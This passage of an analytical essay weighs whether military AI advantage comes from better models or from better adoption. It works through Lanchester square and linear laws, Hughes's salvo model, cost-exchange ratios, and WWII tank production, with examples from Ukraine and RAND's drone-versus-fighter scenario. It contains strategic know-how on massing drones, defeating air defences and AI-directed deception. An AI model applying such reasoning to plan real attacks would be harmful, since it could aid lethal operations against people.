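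Horowitz once shared much of the sceptics' view. In 2016 he, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defences could shoot them down. His later argument depends on drones being so cheap and numerous that shooting down most of them is not enough, even if they are no harder to shoot down than before.

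This reply is less convincing on the need for support and skill. CNAS found that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine, and cheap drones are vulnerable to it too. On-board guidance can protect the last part of the flight from jamming, but the drone still has to reach the right area, and someone has to find the target and plan a route around the defences. Calcara and colleagues accept that drones greatly strengthen a force that uses them alongside artillery, crewed aircraft and jamming.

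*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) doubts that machines can replace large numbers of soldiers. It argues that Western countries have put too much faith in unmanned systems, and that wars between machines will be easier to start and harder to finish. The Hoover essay likewise argues that manpower, industrial endurance and organisation still decide wars. Horowitz agrees about organisation. He told Lindsay that neither the best technology nor the largest quantity is enough to win, and that victory also depends on who works out how to use what they have.

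## The case that adoption matters more than the technology

The case for adoption rests on the expectation that most serious militaries will get similar AI at about the same time, so the advantage will depend on how well each force uses it. A force has adopted a tool, rather than just bought it, when its units have trained with it, its technicians can repair and update it, and its commanders have changed how they fight to make the most of it.

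Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, argues in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that in most tactical revolutions, having a technology such as the tank or the aeroplane first, or even having the best version, mattered less than working out how to use it.

### How electricity changed armies and navies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) bases its case for adoption on the history of electricity. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.

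In the late 19th century, many commentators expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons such as destructive rays. Electricity was more useful for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and instruments that let one officer aim and fire a battleship's guns together. Even experts were poor at predicting which uses would matter. B. A. Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

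Most of these changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Germany finished equipping its air force with radio in 1938, half a century after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

Electricity also changed war indirectly, through industry. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, and this shift made mass production easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for increases like this, though wartime spending must have contributed too.

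They conclude that militaries gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Russia is their main example. In 1904, its forces became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

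Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity, to check whether poverty or officers' dislike of new technology could explain Russia's experience. Russia had 18 submarines before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign ones, so general backwardness cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because crewing 18 submarines takes far fewer skilled people than running communications for an army of millions. Ding and Dafoe also accept that one historical case can support only limited conclusions.

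They expect a large number of competent engineers to matter more to a military's use of AI than a few star researchers. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, although they note that adoption may be getting faster. The Pentagon already uses Maven widely, but electricity also had early military uses, such as the searchlights the French used against the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71.

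### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, the main advocate of precise mass, had already developed what he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can make the necessary changes to recruiting, training or operations.

A technology can require little money but a lot of organisational change, or the reverse. A drone might cost $500, but a brigade that flies hundreds of them a week needs new pilots, workshops and rules about who may order a strike. A staff that uses an expensive secure data centre only to write its usual reports faster hardly has to change. Under Horowitz's theory, a rich but rigid military should find the data centre easier to adopt than the drones.

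Horowitz's theory mainly concerns the armed forces and considers one innovation at a time, whereas Ding and Dafoe emphasise the civilian economy behind them and the combined effect of many innovations. This leads to different expectations for weaker states. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries, though he also gave reasons why it might not, including the cost of computing power. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military can acquire a technology without adopting it widely, just as one that owns a single dynamo has not electrified. Ukraine's success with drones fits both theories, since Ukraine had a strong software industry before the war and strong reasons to change how it fought.

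Horowitz has since applied the idea to frontier AI. He told Schneider, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that people wrongly treat technical breakthroughs and government adoption as the same thing. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government is slow to use them, and that China may make them later but adopt them faster.

### Scharre's "adoption competition"

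Scharre describes the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition". In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he assumes for the sake of argument that American AI labs lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. He puts the US military at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier. He says a one-year lead "means nothing" when the delay is that long.

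A military's AI trails the frontier by the sum of two delays: how far the country's labs are behind, and how long the military takes to field what they produce. Suppose American labs are at the frontier and Chinese labs are one year behind, but American forces take five years to field a system and Chinese forces take three. American forces will then be using AI that is five years behind the frontier, and Chinese forces AI that is four years behind.

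But if both militaries fielded new models within 30 days, as Hegseth has ordered for American forces, the labs' lead would account for almost all the difference between them. So adoption matters most while it is slow, and a military that gets much better at it has more reason to care about having the best model. Militaries already adopt some software faster than Scharre estimates. Claude had been on the market for about three years at most when Central Command used it against Iran in 2026.

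Scharre also uses the budget to argue that AI is not the priority defence leaders say it is. In the October 2025 interview, he cited a Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier that AI accounted for about 1 percent of US defence spending. The Pentagon had no good figure of its own. He said the department's spending showed that its real priority was the F-35 fighter.

The share has probably grown since. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, including $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, according to the news site DefenseScoop (2026). The news site MeriTalk reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, or 3.9 percent of the total. Most of that is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion under a broader heading,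 "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". These categories may overlap and include things other than AI, so they don't give an exact share. Spending is also a poor measure of adoption, because a force can buy software that its units hardly use.

### Analytic superiority

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes what a force has to do well besides obtaining a good model. Robert Grossman runs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency. They argue that militaries should compete for "analytic superiority", the advantage a force gains by collecting data, building models from it and deploying them in military systems, while stopping the enemy from doing the same.

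Adoption takes computing infrastructure, models, operations that use the models, and a strategy for choosing which uses are worth the effort. In most armed forces, separate organisations run the computers, build the models and use them in the field, so a good model can easily get stuck between them.

Grossman and Goldman give an example from the Second World War. Radar showed British controllers where German bombers were, but the controllers still had to direct fighters to meet them. A simple rule for plotting the fighters' course raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude, and it also saved several minutes.

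The drone war in Ukraine is a more recent example. In 2024 Ukraine got past Russian jamming without a frontier model, by giving cheap drones software that locks onto a patch of pixels. More expensive weapons have had such software since the 1970s. Russia regained an advantage in 2025 without a better model of any kind, by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot block.

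Grossman and Goldman criticise Hegseth's January 2026 strategy on these grounds. They say it concentrates on the newest and most powerful models, gives too little attention to getting successful experiments into regular service, and lacks a plan for choosing among possible uses. In their view, a working model in the field always provides more operational value than a better one in the laboratory. That claim is too strong, since a deployed model that mistakes civilian lorries for military ones could do more harm than no model.

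### What Chinese military writers say about integration

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also treat putting AI to use as a hard problem. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Many are about building AI into the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The PLA writers want software to recognise and track targets, combine information from land, sea, air and space, coordinate groups of drones, and keep data moving when communications are poor.

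Several of them describe serious obstacles. The PLA is short of real-world data, especially from underwater sensors and complex air combat. Its commanders also need to learn what AI can and cannot do. The *PLA Daily* wrote that however good the violin is, "what really matters is the skill of the player". The PLA has long complained that some officers cannot assess a situation or make operational decisions on their own. Such officers may not notice when the software is wrong. Proposed remedies include standard training courses, artificial data, and temporary postings to civilian projects that use AI.

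Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI for faster battlefield decisions and for cooperation between many machines. Chinese state television has since reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

The researchers could read only summaries of many of the articles. They also warn that academic journals may not reflect what PLA units do, and that official media may leave out embarrassing weaknesses. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese officers take integration seriously, but weak evidence on whether they are ahead of the Americans in doing it.

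### When the technology is the obstacle

Training and reorganisation cannot help if no available system can do the job. Wang and colleagues judged that the AI of late 2025 was well suited to identifying and classifying possible targets, but lacked the reliable understanding of cause and effect that tactical decisions require. They expected that automating those decisions would probably take a "step change" in AI quality. If newer models can make such decisions, better technology will have removed the obstacle.

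Sometimes immature technology and slow adoption are both obstacles. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Schneider that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz replied that militaries probably underestimate how fast AI will improve, but that bureaucracy and budgets could delay such aircraft until 2040 even if the software is good enough sooner.

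Better technology can also make adoption easier. Joshi said that an elite Ukrainian drone pilot might hit the target 70 to 75 percent of the time, and that drones with AI guidance do better than that after about 30 minutes of pilot training. An army that is bad at training people would gain a lot from AI guidance, which would partly make up for that weakness. In such a case, it makes little sense to ask whether technology or adoption matters more.

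### How to tell whether a force has adopted better

This view risks circular reasoning, because after a war it is easy to say that the winner must have adopted its technology better. "Analytic superiority" is especially prone to this because it includes model quality, so a force that won purely because it had a stronger model would still count as having it.

A dispute over Horowitz's theory shows how hard it is to tell whether a group could not adopt a tactic or did not want to. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones were less likely to take up suicide bombing, which he attributed to their being less flexible. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response*, object that he counted every group that did not use the tactic as unable to adopt it, when some may not have wanted to. They also dispute his measure of age, which he calculated by subtracting a group's founding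 year from 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old.

Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have planned to use the tactic from the start. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how much each group stood to gain from suicide bombing, the effect of organisational flexibility was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz disputes that measure, which relies on how many armoured vehicles the group's enemy had. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisational problems slow the spread of other innovations, including drones.

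To get independent evidence, analysts would have to measure adoption before they know who won. They could record how long each force takes to bring a new model into routine use, what share of its units have trained with it, and how soon those units get new software after the enemy finds a countermeasure. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking Chinese exercises, field tests and deployments, which could supply some of this information. Analysts would also have to check whether each force wanted the technology, since a military may not adopt a tool it has little use for.

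Wars in which both sides have much the same equipment would be the most informative, because better technology could not explain the result. A military could also run an experiment with three similar units. Two would get the same adequate model, but one would train for three months and the other for a day. The third would get a frontier model and a day of training. If the unit with three months of training did best in a realistic exercise, that would support the case for adoption. If the unit with the frontier model beat it, the technology would have mattered more for that task.

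## How many cheap weapons match one good one

A force that buys cheap weapons needs to know how many it takes to beat a better one. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed equations for this kind of problem during the First World War, and analysts still use them. *Simplified Model of a Symmetric Tactical Air War* (Giamboni, Mengel and Dishington, 1951), a paper from the research organisation RAND, adapted them to fighting between air forces. The number needed depends on how the two sides fight. If one weapon is nine times as lethal as another, a force may need three times as many of the weaker weapon in one kind of battle and nine times as many in another.

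### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that force A has A units, force B has B units, and everyone can see and shoot at the enemy. Each unit of A destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each unit of B destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives:

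aA² − bB² = constant

This quantity never changes during the battle, so if aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger, and A will still have units when B has none. Comparing aA² with bB² therefore predicts the winner, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

In this kind of battle, doubling a force's size makes it four times as strong, while doubling the lethality of each unit only makes it twice as strong. This is because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire across more units.

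MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, describes a red force with twice as many units as a green force, but green's units are three times as effective. Red wins, because 2² is more than 3. But if 100 green units can fight the 200 red units in two groups of 100, one group at a time, green wins both fights and finishes with about 58 units. The larger force therefore has good reason to seek one big battle, and the smaller, better force to avoid it.

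*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states that the law assumes both forces are exposed and every unit can target the enemy directly. The law also leaves out reinforcements.

### The linear law

Only a few swordsmen can fight at once in a narrow mountain pass, so the rest of a large army has to wait. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes such a battle as a series of one-on-one duels. Extra soldiers replace the fallen but do not add to the number fighting at any moment, so an army's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. Under this linear law, the side with the larger product of lethality and numbers (aA or bB) wins.

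Artillery can produce the same result. If gunners know that the enemy is somewhere in a wood but cannot see individual tanks, they have to shell the whole wood. They will hit more tanks if they fire more guns, but also if the wood contains more tanks. Each side's losses therefore depend on both sides' numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Here *a* and *b* measure the effect of unaimed fire. Dividing and integrating as before gives aA − bB = constant. A larger force still has more guns, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels one of the two advantages of numbers under aimed fire. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) matches one version of the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat, the other to modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

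A force can sometimes choose which law applies to its enemy. MacKay points out that tanks spread along the edge of a wood can aim at an enemy in the open, who has to fire back blindly. Spreading the tanks over twice the area halves the effect of that blind fire. Analysts call this mix of aimed and blind fire the ambush model.

### RAND's 300 and 950 aircraft

RAND returned to the question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI might change the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and defence. The paper suggests that American forces look for ways to use AI that exploit mass.

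According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* *Robots*, the RAND example sets 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, against 950 simpler drones. The two laws give opposite results:

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 advanced fighters | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 simple drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
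| Winner | Simple drones | Advanced fighters |
| Winner's aircraft left | about 304 | about 194 |

The number of survivors, 304, is the square root of the difference between 902,500 and 810,000. Under the linear law the difference is 1,750, which divided by nine gives 194 surviving fighters.

A fighter that is nine times as lethal as a drone destroys nine drones for each fighter lost only when the two forces are equal in number. In this battle the fighters start by destroying about 2.8 drones for each fighter lost, and that ratio falls as the drones' numerical advantage grows. By the end the fighters have destroyed 646 drones, or just over two per fighter. A side can therefore destroy more weapons than it loses and still be defeated.

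The cheaper swarm wins only narrowly, and ScienceBlog's claim that it wins "every time" holds only if the numbers stay the same. The break-even point is 900 drones, so the fighters would win if 51 of the 950 drones failed to take off. They would also win if each fighter were slightly more than ten times as lethal as a drone, rather than nine times.

The drones also need to be able to attack in large numbers at once. MacKay considers a small, very effective force that has targets all around it, while its many opponents get in one another's way or cannot all get within range. He assumes that the larger side's kill rate depends on how many enemies remain, not on its own size. With RAND's figures in his equations, the drones would fall from 950 to about 229 by the time they had destroyed half of the fighters. The remaining 150 fighters would then win even if the rest of the battle followed the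 square law. Software that coordinates hundreds of drones could matter a great deal, since without it the larger force might never benefit from its size.

### The Me 262 and the Mustang

The factor of nine comes from the air war over Germany. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND researchers gave the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, roughly a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Since the square root of nine is three, the square law implies that the Americans could have matched the jets with three times as many Mustangs. The researchers suggest that nine is probably about as large an advantage as one side can get against a sophisticated opponent of similar strength.

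By April 1944, American fighters outnumbered Germany's conventional ones by six or eight to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets*. Under the square law, each German fighter would have had to be 36 to 64 times as lethal as an American one to make up for that.

But the jet's main purpose was to attack bombers. It was supposed to outrun the Mustang escorts and fire its four 30-millimetre cannon at the bombers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 50 of the jets attacked an American raid on 10 April 1945. They shot down ten bombers, their best result in a single mission, but the bombers and their Mustang escorts shot down 30 of the jets. The National WWII Museum counts 63 bombers lost to German jets in the last months of the war.

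These losses fit the claim that numbers can overwhelm a better aircraft, but they do not measure how a jet compared with a Mustang, because the aircraft lost to the jets that day were bombers, whose gunners also fired at the jets. One old aircraft is also weak evidence for a limit on quality. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost about a hundred tanks for each coalition tank lost, although Iraq was not a peer and coalition aircraft destroyed some of its tanks. If AI-driven research produced a gap of that size between great powers, RAND's limit would no longer hold. Under the square law, an army would need ten times as many weapons to offset a hundredfold advantage in lethality.

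### What the same budget buys

A finance ministry will want to know which weapon to buy with a given budget. Suppose the advanced weapon is *q* times as lethal as the cheap one (the quality ratio) and costs *p* times as much (the price ratio). A budget that buys *N* advanced weapons will then buy *pN* cheap ones.

Under the square law, the advanced force has a strength of qN² and the cheap force has a strength of (pN)², so the cheap force wins if p is greater than √q. Under the linear law, the strengths are qN and pN, so the cheap force wins if p is greater than q.

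| How many times as lethal (q) | Price ratio the cheap force needs, square law | Price ratio the cheap force needs, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 2 | more than 4 |
| 9 | more than 3 | more than 9 |
| 25 | more than 5 | more than 25 |
| 100 | more than 10 | more than 100 |

RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The same money would therefore buy 4.7 drones for each J-20. If the J-20 were nine times as lethal, the drones would win under the square law, which requires them to outnumber the J-20s by more than three to one, but lose under the linear law, which requires more than nine to one.

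At that price ratio, 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 advanced fighters. This is RAND's main reason for thinking that AI changes the trade-off between quality and quantity. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than its opponent, but removing the pilot could let it field the larger force for less money.

However, the ratio of nine compares fighters from 1945, while the ratio of 4.7 compares a modern jet with a robotic aircraft that is still experimental. A J-20 could be more than nine times as lethal as such a drone. Under the square law, it would be the better purchase if it were more than about 22 times (4.7²) as lethal.

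The rule also helps in deciding how much AI to put into each aircraft. Suppose a better on-board computer adds 20 percent to a combat drone's price. The same budget buys fewer drones, so under the square law each one has to be 44 percent more effective to compensate (1.2² = 1.44). Under the linear law, 20 percent is enough. An upgrade that doubles effectiveness is worth buying under the square law if it adds less than 41 percent to the price. ScienceBlog reports a related warning from RAND that the Pentagon should resist giving every robot exquisite specifications.

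### Mixed forces and decoys

Militaries can usually buy a mix of advanced and cheap weapons. MacKay shows that under the square law, a mixed force's strength is its total firepower multiplied by its total number of units. Suppose that the 300 advanced fighters and 950 drones in RAND's example cost the same, so that splitting the budget equally buys 150 fighters and 475 drones. If each fighter has a firepower of 9 and each drone has a firepower of 1, the mixed force has a total firepower of 9 × 150 + 475 = 1,825. Multiplying that by its 625 aircraft gives a strength of about 1.14 million, compared with 810,000 for 300 fighters and 902,500 for 950 drones.

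The mixture does well because the drones absorb most of the enemy's fire while the fighters do most of the killing. This supports Horowitz's high-low mix, but the gain depends on price. If a fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the best mixture puts only about 9 percent of the budget into fighters and does hardly any better than drones alone. The formula also assumes that the enemy shoots at both types equally, but an enemy that could pick out the fighters would destroy them first.

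Decoys have no firepower, but they increase the number of targets if the enemy cannot tell them from real aircraft. Adding 35 convincing decoys to RAND's 300 fighters would raise the force's strength to 2,700 × 335 = 904,500, enough to beat the 950 drones. The side with the drones could also buy decoys.

The RAND researchers expect AI to make deception more systematic. ScienceBlog describes their "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. A deceived enemy would waste aimed shots on decoys or have to shell whole areas, which would move the battle towards the linear law. AI that finds targets would have the opposite effect. The researchers doubt that it will completely overcome deception, because even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

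A common mistake is to count each advanced weapon as several simpler ones and then square the total, which makes advanced weapons look much stronger than they are. MacKay warns against counting a tank as, say, 30 soldiers in this way. In RAND's example, counting each of the 300 fighters as nine drones and squaring the result would give 2,700², or 7.29 million, which is nine times the correct figure. The number of fighters should be squared first and then multiplied by their quality, because a fighter with the firepower of nine drones is still only one target.

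### Upkeep and support

Only working aircraft can fight, so the square law squares availability along with numbers. If a force has N aircraft and 50 percent of them work, its strength is proportional to (0.5N)². Raising availability to 80 percent multiplies its strength by (0.8 ÷ 0.5)², or 2.56. To get the same gain, the force would have to buy 60 percent more aircraft or make each one 2.56 times as lethal. Under the linear law, raising availability to 80 percent multiplies strength by only 1.6.

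Maintenance could easily decide RAND's example, so cheap aircraft also have to be cheap to maintain. If 80 percent of the fighters worked but only 50 percent of the drones did, 240 fighters would meet 475 drones. The fighters would have a strength of 518,400 against the drones' 225,625 and would win comfortably. With the percentages reversed, the drones would have nearly three times the fighters' strength.

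Maintenance takes people who could otherwise be fighting. MacKay works out the best division for a force in which the effectiveness of each fighting unit rises in proportion to the support it gets. Out of N units, P fight and N − P support them, so the force's strength is proportional to:

((N − P) ÷ P) × P² = P(N − P)

The force's total effectiveness is greatest when half of its units fight and half support them. If 10 percent more support makes each fighting unit only about 5 percent more effective, the best share for support falls to a quarter.

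In the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the Allies had about 0.8 support troops for each fighting soldier and the Germans had about 0.5. MacKay calculates that if the Allied ratio was ideal for the Allies, cutting support to the German ratio would have reduced overall Allied effectiveness by only about 2 percent. At least in this simple model, a force can have somewhat more or less support than is ideal without losing much effectiveness.

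### Salvos of missiles and drones

Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets and shells gradually wear down the enemy. Missiles arrive in groups, do heavy damage when they hit, and can be shot down on the way. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that one-way drones are like missiles in these ways, so analysts need a model other than Lanchester's for them.

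The usual choice is the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher. Suppose that A ships each fire *m* accurate missiles at B ships, each of which can shoot down *d* missiles, and that *h* hits put a ship out of action. Then:

ships lost by B = (mA − dB) ÷ h

If the answer is negative, B loses no ships. B's losses also cannot exceed the number of ships it has. Only the missiles beyond what the defence can stop do damage.

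If a base can shoot down 40 drones in one attack, a salvo of 40 does no harm, 50 drones score ten hits, and 100 score 60. Doubling the salvo from 50 to 100 produces six times as many hits. An attacker who sends the same 100 drones in five groups of 20 scores no hits, provided the base can reload between attacks.

Modest AI can be very valuable when the number of weapons reaching a target is close to the number its defences can shoot down. Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones at a base that can shoot down 40. If jamming sends half the drones off course, 50 reach the base and ten get through. If better guidance brings 80 to the base, 40 get through, so a 60 percent increase in arrivals quadruples the damage. But if the base could shoot down 90, it would stop all 80, and the attacker would need more drones or ones that were harder to hit.

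According to Davis, Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, and found the opposite. A hypothetical battle illustrates why. Each of three large warships can fire 12 missiles, shoot down eight, and survive one hit but not two. Each of nine small boats can fire four missiles and shoot down one, and sinks after one hit. Each fleet can fire 36 missiles in total. If the boats fire first, 12 missiles get past the warships' defences, twice as many as needed to destroy all three. If the warships fire first, 27 missiles get through and all nine boats sink.

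The fleet that finds the other first wins here, whether it is the better-protected warships or the more numerous boats. This is the point of Hughes's maxim, "Fire effectively first". In a contest like this, AI that shortens the search by a few minutes may be worth more than a tougher ship or several more boats.

Davis applies the idea to a tank approaching a drone operator. Because the drone has a much longer range than the tank's gun, the operator can make six attacks before the tank can fire back. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of success, the operator would have a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of stopping the tank.

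Davis thinks both models apply on the same battlefield. Troops who gather in large numbers within reach of enemy drones attract more of them, so they should stay dispersed until they have suppressed the drones. They then have to concentrate quickly to take or hold ground, and Lanchester's advantage of numbers applies again. A commander who has only drones can inflict heavy losses on an advancing enemy but still needs troops to take or hold ground.

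### The cost-exchange ratio

Defenders can shoot down drones and missiles, so analysts also compare what the two sides spend. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. If a defender fires two $1 million interceptors to stop a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 40.

The ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Suppose the $50,000 drone is heading for a $500 million radar and has a 30 percent chance of destroying it. The expected loss is $150 million, so it is worth spending $2 million to stop the drone. If the same drone is heading for an empty shed worth $100,000, the defender should save the interceptors, even though the ratio is still 40.

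However, a high cost ratio suggests that the defender would struggle in a long war. An attacker who spends $10 million a month on drones would force this defender to spend $400 million a month to stop them all. A much richer country may be able to afford that, but it can't immediately replace interceptors that take years to make. When few are left, the defender also has to consider whether a later attack will threaten something more valuable. The 2026 war with Iran provided real figures for these costs.

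First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, can do the same job as a Javelin anti-tank missile. Davis estimates that an army could build more than 130 of them for the price of one Javelin. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, the army would get 13 successes for that price. This assumes that money is the limit and that the army has enough pilots to fly 130 drones.

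### How well the models fit real battles

Researchers have tried to fit Lanchester's equations to the battles of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, the Soviet-German tank battle of 1943. MacKay says the fit is not very good, which doesn't surprise him because the square law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and few people keep careful records in such conditions. Good records are more likely to describe a series of small, separate fights.

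The Dupuy Institute tested a related rule from a 1958 US Army manual, which says that a force that outnumbers its enemy three to one should suffer one casualty for every three it inflicts. The square law gives the same ratio at the start of a fight between equally good forces. The institute found little sign of this pattern in engagements from before the First World War, though Lanchester meant his law for modern weapons.

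Evidence from air combat is a more serious problem for RAND's example. Lanchester intended his square law to describe air combat, but losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War did not follow it. Massing aircraft did not bring the tactical advantage he expected.

One response is to estimate the exponent from data. In Jerome Bracken's generalised model, a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by its numbers raised to a power *n*, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. MacKay cites Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles, whose figures imply that *n* is about 0.7, so numbers matter even less than under the linear law.

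On that basis, cheap weapons need a much larger price advantage to win on an equal budget. The cheap force wins only if p exceeds q^(1/n). With q at nine and n at 0.7, the advanced weapon would have to cost more than 23 times as much as the cheap one, far above RAND's price ratio of 4.7. But the best-fitting exponents vary enormously from battle to battle, and MacKay considers this kind of model of little use for predicting a particular battle.

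A planner can still use the laws to see which assumptions a purchase depends on. If a weapon is a good buy even under the linear law, the case for buying it is fairly secure. If it is a good buy only under the square law, the planner needs evidence that the whole force can find the enemy, get within range and fire at the same time.

### Transport, crews and targets out of reach

The equal-budget rule works only if the prices include everything needed to get a weapon into battle. Suppose a drone costs one unit, an advanced fighter costs 4.7, and each aircraft of either type needs transport, ground crew and protected parking that cost another unit. The full costs are then 2 and 5.7, and the price ratio falls from 4.7 to 2.85. With a quality ratio of nine, the drones need a price ratio above three to win even under the square law, so they would lose. If the fighter also needed a pilot and years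 of flying practice, the price ratio would rise again.

For a patrol that can use only the weapons it carries, weight can matter more than price, even though FPV drones are far cheaper than Javelin missiles. Davis puts an FPV drone at about a third of the weight of a Javelin missile, so a soldier could carry three drones in place of one missile. With a one-in-ten success rate, three drones would achieve 0.3 successes on average, so the missile would be the better load if it worked more than 30 percent of the time. Leaving behind the Javelin's launcher, which is almost half the weapon's total weight, would make room for roughly three more drones and raise the break-even point to about 60 percent.

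Cheap weapons cannot destroy some targets, however many are used. CNAS describes FPV drones as tactical weapons that mainly extend the reach of ground forces. Their lethality is zero against an airbase hundreds of kilometres away or a bunker that a small warhead cannot penetrate, and it stays zero when multiplied by the square of their number. A carrier aircraft could bring the drones closer to the airbase, but their price would then have to include the aircraft's cost and the risk of losing it.

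## What earlier wars show about simple weapons made in quantity

The Second World War partly supports the case for cheap weapons. Advocates often cite the simple tanks that Soviet and American factories built by the ten thousand, while Germany built better ones and lost. But the simple tanks broke down and burned more often than their reputation suggests, and the war also produced the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb, among the most advanced technologies of their day.

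### The T-34 and Sherman against the Tiger and Panther

| Tank | Country | Built by 1945 | Weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-34 | Soviet Union | more than 50,000 | 26 to 32 |
| M4 Sherman | United States | about 49,000 | 30 to 33 |
| Panther | Germany | about 6,000 | 45 |
| Tiger I | Germany | about 1,350 | 57 |

Soviet factories reached these numbers by making the T-34 easier to build. According to Weapons and Warfare, they simplified 770 of the tank's parts and eliminated more than 5,600 between 1941 and 1943, and they accepted a design change only if it made the tank simpler or cheaper to build. Military Review's *On the cost of the T-34* puts the price at 269,000 rubles in 1941, 193,000 in 1942 and 135,000 in 1945.

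German tanks varied widely in cost. Without its gun and radio, a Panther cost about 117,000 marks, only a fifth more than the older Panzer III. The Tiger, at about 250,000 marks, was much closer to an exquisite weapon.

The early T-34 was unreliable. The Soviet Union gave one to the Americans in 1942, and in tests at Aberdeen, Maryland, it lasted 343 kilometres before dust got through the air filter and ruined the engine. According to the same evaluation, reproduced by Lost History, the teeth of the transmission gears crumbled. Tank Archives (2013) gives the Soviet reply that all T-34s had received a better filter from 1942. Crews still had to clean and oil it every three to four hours.

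Operation Barbarossa's *The T-34 in WWII* puts Soviet tank losses in 1941 at more than seven for each German tank lost. About 2,300 of the 20,500 tanks the Soviet Union lost that year were T-34s. Poor preparation caused much of this, as some drivers had practised for less than five hours and units were short of radios and spare parts. Over the whole war the Soviet Union lost about 45,000 medium tanks, most of them T-34s.

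Many damaged tanks went back into battle. Tank Archives' *Reliability and Repairs in the 2nd Tank Army* (2017) gives figures for one Soviet army at Kursk in July 1943. The army had 276 T-34s, of which 238 worked, and most of those had no more than 100 hours of engine life left. In the next 16 days, German forces knocked out 235 T-34s, of which only 61 were beyond repair, and another 71 broke down in battle. The total exceeds 276, presumably because workshops returned some tanks that German forces then hit again.

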